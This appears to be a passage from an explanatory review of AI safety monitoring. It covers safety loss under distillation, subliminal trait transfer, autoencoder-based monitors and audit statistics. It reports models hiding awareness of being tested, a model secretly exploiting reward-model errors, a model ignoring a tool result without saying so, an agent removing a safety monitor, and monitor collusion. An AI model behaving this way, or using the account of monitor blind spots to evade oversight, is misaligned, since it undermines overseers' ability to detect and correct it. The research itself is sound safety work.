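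The students started out fairly safe but did not move towards the teacher's rate of unsafe replies. Gemma-2-2B went from 5.0% unsafe replies to an average of 19.7% over several training runs, and it got worse in both common and rare languages. Qwen3-8B went from 5.7% to 8.6%, but the exact size of this rise is uncertain because it is smaller than the 4.6% discrepancy between GPT-4o and human judges on a sample. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9% in one run, which was not a statistically significant change.

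Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's more nuanced replies, which discussed a sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing. Another model classed about a third of the training replies this way. Removing them reduced the damage, and two students ended up safer than before. But the study mainly compared students before and after training, which can't separate the effect of copying a teacher from that of fine-tuning in general.

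*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison. The researchers distilled three larger models into smaller "students" from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The training text either had the special markers that separate user from assistant in a chat or was plain text. The researchers tested all the students in chat format, as customers would use them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on the benchmark where each student got worst.

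| Student and benchmark | Before training | Distilled on plain text | Distilled in chat format | Fine-tuned in chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much harm as distillation, so the main danger for these two was probably further training in chat format. Distillation harmed Llama more than fine-tuning without a teacher did. Training on plain text preserved more of the refusals, but the resulting students followed ordinary instructions less well.

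Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench reached 51% only when both the student and the teacher used the chat format. When just one of them did, it stayed between 17% and 18%. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the damage comes mainly from the student's template.

Chat-format distillation also shifted the direction associated with refusal in the student's activations, and harmful and harmless prompts became harder to tell apart along that direction. A probe that relied on it could get worse at the same time as the model began to refuse less, though Budathoki and colleagues did not test a monitor.

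### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the training data may not stop a student from acquiring a teacher's unwanted trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the sequences. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

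Their explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that produced the trait. On any text, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ, and

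δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about, but it may be too small to produce the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a student's preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% under the system prompt used in training, but only to 13% without one. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one used in training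 could therefore miss an inherited trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, which contradicts the claim that LoRA is necessary. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain over matched controls was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some of the strongest results between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

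Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. This signal is easier to explain, because a teacher that favours bears can give "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions one. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing transferred from one Pythia model to a larger one.

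These experiments used harmless preferences, mostly in small models, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work in which backdoors transferred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the known trait may miss others. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a new version of a model on the outputs of an earlier version with the same base. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* proposes looking for inherited traits in the student's LoRA weights, which doesn't require the training data.

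### What to test again

A developer can keep more of its evidence after some changes than after others:

| Change | What the developer can reuse | What it should measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The probe and probably its threshold | Recall and false positives on a small labelled sample |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled prompts, and often the probe after realignment | Recall at the threshold in use, and how often the model refuses harmful requests |
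| A different model | Labelled prompts and anchors, and perhaps an anchored probe | The probe on the new model's own replies, and all safety tests |
| A distilled student | The teacher's test prompts, but not its results | The same as for a different model, with the languages and prompt format that customers use, plus tests for the teacher's known faults |

Labels for prompts remain valid because the prompts stay the same. Labels for replies don't, since the new model writes different ones.

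Customers who use a model through an API see only its text. In everyday use, they might not notice if the provider compressed the model, merged an adapter into it or substituted a student under the same name. They could repeat a fixed set of harmful prompts every month, but a small set would detect only large changes. With 200 prompts, a change like Gemma's would raise the number of unsafe replies from about 10 to 39. A change like Qwen's would raise it from about 11 to 17, which could easily be chance. Customers can't run this test on the provider's probes, because they don't see the scores. Duan calls a stale probe "invisible without remeasurement", and only the provider, or an auditor with access to the activations, can remeasure it.

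## What do explanations of a model's internals prove?

A probe's score doesn't explain what the model is doing. Researchers have built other tools to describe what activations mean. Sparse autoencoders break an activation vector into features that people can label, and natural language autoencoders describe it in English. If the descriptions were reliable, a developer could look for hidden goals in a new model without labelled examples of the harm they might cause. The descriptions have been informative so far, but a description can fit an activation well and still be wrong about what the activation does.

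### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature values f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction of length one, and f gives the amount of each direction in the mix. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

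The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance.

For example, suppose a model has two activations per token and the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 2.8λ. It also equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the description with one feature. Real dictionaries are far larger. One that OpenAI trained for GPT-4o has about 512,000 features, and it keeps only the 64 largest values for each token instead of using a penalty.

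The training loss doesn't require features to mean anything to people. Researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it has its highest values. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict well where a feature is active even if it describes only something that correlates with what the feature does.

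### Do the features make better monitors?

Researchers hoped that a monitor built on a few meaningful features would stay more accurate on new traffic than a probe on raw activations, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compared the two on GPT-4o, using them to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

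The ordinary probe used the activations at the last token. The sparse autoencoder probe took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and used the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. Tillman and Mossing also tried "prompted probing". They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, ran the model on it, and applied a probe to the last token. This takes extra compute because the model has to process the text again.

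Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, sparse autoencoder probes were about as good as prompted probes, and both beat ordinary probes on most tasks. To see how the probes handled new kinds of data, the researchers trained harassment and violence probes on English text and tested them on other languages, then trained them on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four comparisons, sparse autoencoder probes did worse on the new data than ordinary probes that had scored equally well on familiar data. Prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary ones in all four.

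The ordinary probe was also a weak baseline because it read only the last token. McKenzie and colleagues had found that such probes consistently worked badly, so part of the features' advantage may have come from reading the whole text. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the maximum or the average of raw activations, and neither helped, but they didn't try a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods that used several tokens and no autoencoder. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

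Google DeepMind's results were more clearly negative. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better, and the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the project, reports that the unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks, and that features which seem easy to interpret often stay inactive when the concept they seem to represent is present.

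Features can still help a developer understand a monitor. With enough training data, Tillman and Mossing needed only ten features to detect harassment about as well as their better monitors did. A developer can read ten labels and notice one that has nothing to do with harassment, which is much harder with thousands of raw activations.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, May 2026) reports a perfect AUROC of 1.00 for each of ten monitors based on single features. The study used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder had a feature that was most active when that name was the right answer, and the monitors are ten of these features.

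The AUROC stayed at 1.00 when Munigety replaced the places and objects with new ones, and when the sentences had a different structure. The scores still shifted relative to the threshold, so false alarms rose from 1% to 3% with new places and objects and to 4% with the new sentence structure. A higher threshold removed nearly all the false alarms, but a developer would have to know that the traffic had changed before raising it.

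A simple text search for "Mary" would also have achieved the perfect score of 1.00, because none of the negative examples contained the name. The test shows that the features detect a name, but not that they detect whether the name is the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation with features from its own dictionary. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that uses English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, in the place where the model would normally receive a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training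 minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbaliser's description of h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English either, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both modules on summaries written by another Claude model. They asked that model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of these summaries.

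Success is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The method takes too much compute for live monitoring. Applying it to every token of a 1,000-token reply would generate about 500,000 tokens of descriptions. Anthropic uses it mainly for audits, where researchers can run it on a few suspicious transcripts.

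### What the audits found

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

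In another case, the auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

The most important finding for safety testing concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One test checks whether Claude resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned a test, but one description of its internals read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

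Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although this awareness was never explicit in the model's output for those tests. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when they should:

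- They compared tests with real use. The readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests. In a sample of coding sessions from ordinary work at Anthropic, they flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The readings rose and fell accordingly on all six tests they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

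These checks make it likely that the readings track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this needn't be a belief, because activations that merely represented the prompt as artificial, or as formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, which fits their objection. The steering check has a further weakness. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have partly described the added vector.

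The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one token showed awareness. If tokens were independent, a transcript rate of 16% with 50 tokens would become about 50% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests, not for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

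Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder to the simpler method of asking the model whether it thinks it was in a test. First, a model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it missed the first time, while the verbaliser sees only one activation vector. Second, a deceptive model might lie, but training rewards the verbaliser only for descriptions that help rebuild the activation. However, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the same model. Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitor might collude with a model whose weights it shares, and that a monitoring prompt could trigger this. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it doesn't run the model again.

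### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the text. The rate of such fabrications stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's claims about general themes were right more often than its claims about details. Given a text on Korean history, for example, it might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

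The reconstructor gives little help in finding errors in a description. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this more directly on one openly released autoencoder. The reconstructor converted competing descriptions into vectors, and Denamganaï checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The right description was closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than a copy with one claim made false in only 60% of 35 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 73%, so the second result could be due to chance.

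The test treats the verbaliser's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons were probably between two partly false descriptions. Still, the result is to be expected, because the training never requires the verbaliser to rule out a similar but false description. Denamganaï also tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about the model's plans, which are the main reason to use the tool, could be harder or easier to get right.

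Šekrst and Geld explain how a false explanation can still produce a good reconstruction. For example, a description might link an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The claim about the model's purpose could then be false or missing with little effect on the reconstruction score.

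The two modules could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, and that two obvious changes to the training failed to fix it. The autoencoders that people use show little sign of it. Paraphrasing Anthropic's descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and Denamganaï found much the same. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reducing invented content by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

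### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about an internal feature or a description can support four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. It correlates with a behaviour in the data that the researchers examined.
2. It predicts the behaviour on new data.
3. It influences the behaviour, because altering it changes what the model does.
4. It accounts for all of the behaviour, so nothing else in the model could produce it.

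Šekrst and Geld give a good example of the third claim. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model answered "Austin", and a feature for Texas was active while it computed the answer. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the experiment would probably have failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar experiments with descriptions. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half of the attempts succeeded cleanly.

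In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word for the new answer, as the "mouse" edit might have. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about them.

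| Finding | Strongest claim supported | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Features detect harassment and violence | Predicts on new data | Ordinary probes sometimes transferred better to new languages |
| Features detect harmful intent | Predicts on new data | Ordinary probes did better on unfamiliar prompts |
| Features for names in GPT-2 | Influences behaviour | The effect shrank when the sentences changed |
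| Planned rhyme with "rabbit" | Influences behaviour | The edit worked about half the time |
| Reward for even numbers | Influences behaviour | The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur on Anthropic's public API |
| Answer of 491 worked out in advance | Predicts, with an estimate of influence | The attribution graph estimated the effect without altering the model |
| User represented as Russian | Predicts the faulty training data | The discovery explains where the behaviour came from, not how the model produced it |
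| Unspoken recognition of tests | Predicts under new conditions | Nobody can check the belief itself |

None of these findings supports the fourth claim, and a high reconstruction score wouldn't establish it either. Munigety's autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the 15 features linked to names explained only 31%. Even after Munigety removed all 15, GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98% of prompts, so it evidently had other ways to find it.

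### Why influence may not carry over

Removing one of Munigety's features reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.89 logits on familiar sentences, 0.79 on sentences with new places and objects, and 0.42 on sentences with the new structure. The features were nearly as active on the new structure as on familiar sentences, so a developer who checked only their activity would have missed the drop in their effect.

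Removing a feature can change a model's output on test prompts but not on new traffic if the model has more than one route to that output. Suppose a model refuses a request if feature A or feature B is active, and only A is active on the test prompts. Removing A stops every refusal, so A appears to control refusals. On new traffic, both features are active. A still detects the harmful requests, but removing it doesn't stop the refusals because B is enough to cause them. The original experiment couldn't reveal this because B was never active on the test prompts.

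The choice of model and layer matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the activation for the planned rhyme instead of adding a vector to it. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer that earlier researchers had linked to planning.

As with probes, a feature can make a useful monitor even if the model doesn't depend on it. The feature's influence on the model matters if the developer wants to suppress the feature to prevent harm, or to claim the model is safe because the feature is inactive. Munigety's experiments suggest that the developer should test each use separately on new traffic. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the task was artificial, so the effect may be a different size in larger models.

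### What it means to find nothing

Anthropic has tested whether its tools can uncover a hidden motive that researchers planted in a model. The researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer such recipes. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of these habits.

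Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data used to plant it. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but most audits still missed the motive.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive like this one. If an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Repeating the audit would help less than running independent audits, because every attempt would use the same tool and share its blind spots.

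The same experiments suggest some blind spots. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the motive behind them. A developer auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that the model was exploiting reward-model errors.

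A tool can even miss something explicit in the model's own text. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's text did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as a backdoor trigger that the model itself can't describe.

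### Amodei's hope and Nanda's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability can become a reliable test of models. He argues that developers who test only behaviour can find jailbreaks only by trial and error. If researchers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that banks and other organisations where mistakes could do serious harm could use models more widely if someone could set firm limits on the models' behaviour.

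The argument for examining a model's internals is strongest for deception. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, so a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's audits provide some evidence of this kind. Auditors found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so, and where a motive had been planted, they sometimes found it without access to the training data. Tools that work 15% of the time may also improve.

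Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. The methods also struggle to prove that deception is absent, which Nanda considers a basic limitation. He co-authored the studies by Smith and Kantamneni and their colleagues that reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a method those researchers had wanted to succeed.

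Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer among several rather than relying on behaviour instead, because a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around behavioural tests. He suggests that the other layers could include honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions, and fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming. An imperfect reading can still be valuable because it may catch a case that the other layers miss.

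Both sides have since put more emphasis on practical uses. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda said that his team had turned from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on safety-related tasks. He cited Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

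In its May 2026 summary, Anthropic claims that natural language autoencoders have meaningfully improved its ability to audit models for hidden motives. It also calls the planted motive a toy example and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This use of the tools is close to the role Nanda recommends, although Anthropic expects to make them cheaper and more reliable.

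The remaining disagreement is about whether a clean reading could ever justify confidence that a model isn't deceptive. The evidence so far favours Nanda, because the tools miss most planted motives and often report false details. Better results on planted motives would strengthen Amodei's case, especially if the auditors didn't know which layer to read or what kind of motive to expect. Šekrst and Geld identify a problem that such results wouldn't solve. Researchers can confirm a planted motive because they put it there, but they have no such record for a publicly released model. They would still have to assume that its motives are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

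## What can be concluded from alerts, and from their absence?

If an audit seldom finds hidden motives that are present, finding none is weak evidence of safety. The same problem applies to live monitors, which raise no alert on almost all the exchanges they score. What a developer can conclude from the absence of an alert depends on both the monitor's error rates and how rare harm is.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and a probe scores every exchange with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. These figures are invented, and the recall and false positive rate are better than most measured results for probes on unfamiliar traffic.

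### Ten thousand alerts a day

The probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones, or 0.1%. Only 90 of its roughly 10,090 alerts, or 0.9%, are correct.

An alert raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, which is easily enough to justify a closer look but not enough to block a user. The absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 1 in a million. Most of the reassurance would be there without the probe, because harm is rare.

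The number of alerts is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If nobody misused the service, the probe would still raise about 10,000 alerts a day, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100. If harmful use doubled, the developer would see 90 extra alerts a day, which is within the normal variation, so the developer would have to review the alerts to notice the increase.

The probe's overall accuracy of about 99.9% doesn't help either, for the same reason that high fidelity means little when flags are rare. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gives the general relation for medical triage. If a system's answer includes the truth in at least 1 − α of all cases, and a share π of cases are the ones that matter, the guarantee on recall is only

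recall ≥ max(0, 1 − α/π)

In a lung cancer dataset where π was 22.8%, a 90% guarantee ensured detection of only 56% of the important cases. In the example here, α is 0.1% and π is 0.001%, so the guaranteed recall is zero.

### Adding a second stage

The developer could send the 10,090 flagged exchanges to a language model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the language model flags 81 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones. About 45% of the remaining alerts are correct, and the combined system misses 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

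Independence here means that the language model is no more likely to misclassify an exchange that the probe misclassified than any other exchange with the same true label. This is doubtful, because many of the probe's false alarms will be things like security professionals' questions, which look suspicious to a language model too. If the language model flags 20% of these false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alerts remain and only 4% of the alerts are correct. A developer can check this by measuring the language model's false positive rate on a labelled sample of the probe's alerts.

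### Auditing the unflagged traffic

Reviewing the alerts, however carefully, reveals nothing about the 10 cases that the probe missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for review. If every unflagged exchange were harmful, the reviewers would still see the same alerts with the same labels, so no calculation based on those labels can rule this out. Lawyers who use software to search for documents relevant to a case have the same problem, and they sample the documents that the software did not select.

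OpenAI's random 5% sample serves the same purpose. In the example, 5% of the unflagged traffic is about 500,000 exchanges a day. Each of the ten harmful exchanges that the probe misses in a day has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so even a flawless audit would find nothing on about three days in five.

A clean audit does put a limit on how many cases the probe could have missed. Suppose that a fraction p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful. The chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time satisfies

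(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For example, zero complications in 300 operations are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

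If 500,000 reviews find no misses, p could still be as high as 6 in a million, or about 60 missed cases among the day's unflagged exchanges. (An exact calculation for sampling without replacement gives 58.) If people have reviewed all the alerts and confirmed 90 of them, the developer can claim a recall of at least 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. The reviews are therefore far from enough to confirm the probe's true recall of 90%.

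To rule out ten or more missed cases at 95% confidence, a random audit would have to cover about 26% of the unflagged traffic and find no missed cases. Choosing exchanges more cleverly does not get around this without assumptions about where the missed cases are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a minimum number of reviews for any valid audit, including one that chooses each exchange based on earlier results. In the example, an audit that succeeds 95% of the time when the probe has missed nothing would need about 900,000 reviews on average.

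Running the audit for longer helps more. Over 30 days, the 5% audit covers about 15 million exchanges and should find about 15 missed cases. If it finds exactly 15, the 95% interval is 5.6 to 16.5 missed cases a day, which implies recall between about 85% and 94%. This estimate is useful, but it is an average over the month and is available only at the end.

### What the 95% refers to

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, applies the same bound to false alarms and sets out its conditions. In its example, it takes 2,995 clean reviews to get the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The developer must fix the monitor and the number of reviews in advance. A developer who keeps reviewing until the result looks good enough needs a different method. The cases must also be independent, because 250 variants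 of one user's request provide much less evidence than 250 requests from different people.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound means only that audits of this kind produce a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance of fewer than 60 missed cases. To get a probability, the developer has to state how likely it thought each number of missed cases was before the audit. Suppose it gave a 90% chance to 10 missed cases a day and a 10% chance to 60. The chance of a clean audit is 60% if there are 10 and 4.6% if there are 60, so after a clean audit the chance of 60 missed cases is under 1%.

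*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this approach. It warns that a 95% upper limit, though chosen to be conservative, can lead to poor decisions when people use it for planning. A developer that hired staff to handle 60 missed cases a day would be planning for a figure that the data only failed to rule out. The approach's weakness is that the 90% would most likely come from tests before release, which may not apply to live traffic. It seems best to report both the limit and the probability, and to state the assumption behind the probability.

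Either figure covers only exchanges that could have been sampled. An audit of Tuesday's chats sets no limit for Wednesday, when a new jailbreak may be circulating, or for business customers whose content the developer doesn't keep. The absence of alerts is also uninformative if the monitor was off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes an agent that removed a safety monitor while copying code.

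A limit on misses across all traffic can also hide a total failure in one part of it. If 1% of the exchanges are in Swahili, about 5,000 of the 500,000 reviews will cover Swahili exchanges. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the 100,000 unflagged Swahili exchanges could be harmful, or 60 cases, the same limit as for all traffic. All the misses that the audit allows could therefore be in Swahili, and the probe might not work in that language at all.

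### Reviewers who make mistakes

At one minute per exchange, 500,000 reviews would take about 1,000 people eight hours. Language models will have to do most of this work, and they make mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only a share s of the missed cases it reads, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(n·s). If s is 70%, the limit rises from 60 missed cases to about 86, and if s is 50%, it rises to 120. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume perfect labels in their main results, but they give a limited extension for reviewers whose recall has a known minimum.

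The reviewer's false alarms are a bigger nuisance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges in each day's audit, which on average contains half a real case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a language model's raw verdicts give biased estimates and explains how to correct them using a set that people have also labelled. If the reviewer has recall s and false positive rate f, and flags a share r of the sample, the corrected rate of harm is

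θ = (r − f)/(s − f)

This works well when harm is common. When harm is as rare as in the example, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in f changes the estimate by more than 1,000 cases a day. People therefore have to check the 500 flagged exchanges. Their checks remove the false alarms but don't recover any harmful exchanges the reviewer passed.

New kinds of failure are even harder to recognise, because one odd exchange may look like an accident. Williams and colleagues assumed in their simulated deployments that their audit would identify any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. If so, a new failure would have to occur about 310 times a day to have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times among 500,000 sampled exchanges.

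### What old labels say about new traffic

Labels are slow and expensive, so developers would like to predict a monitor's performance on new traffic from old labels and unlabelled new exchanges. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a prediction requires. For a classifier h from some family, such as all linear probes on one layer, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

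ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

The left side is the classifier's error on the new traffic (T, for target). The terms on the right are as follows.

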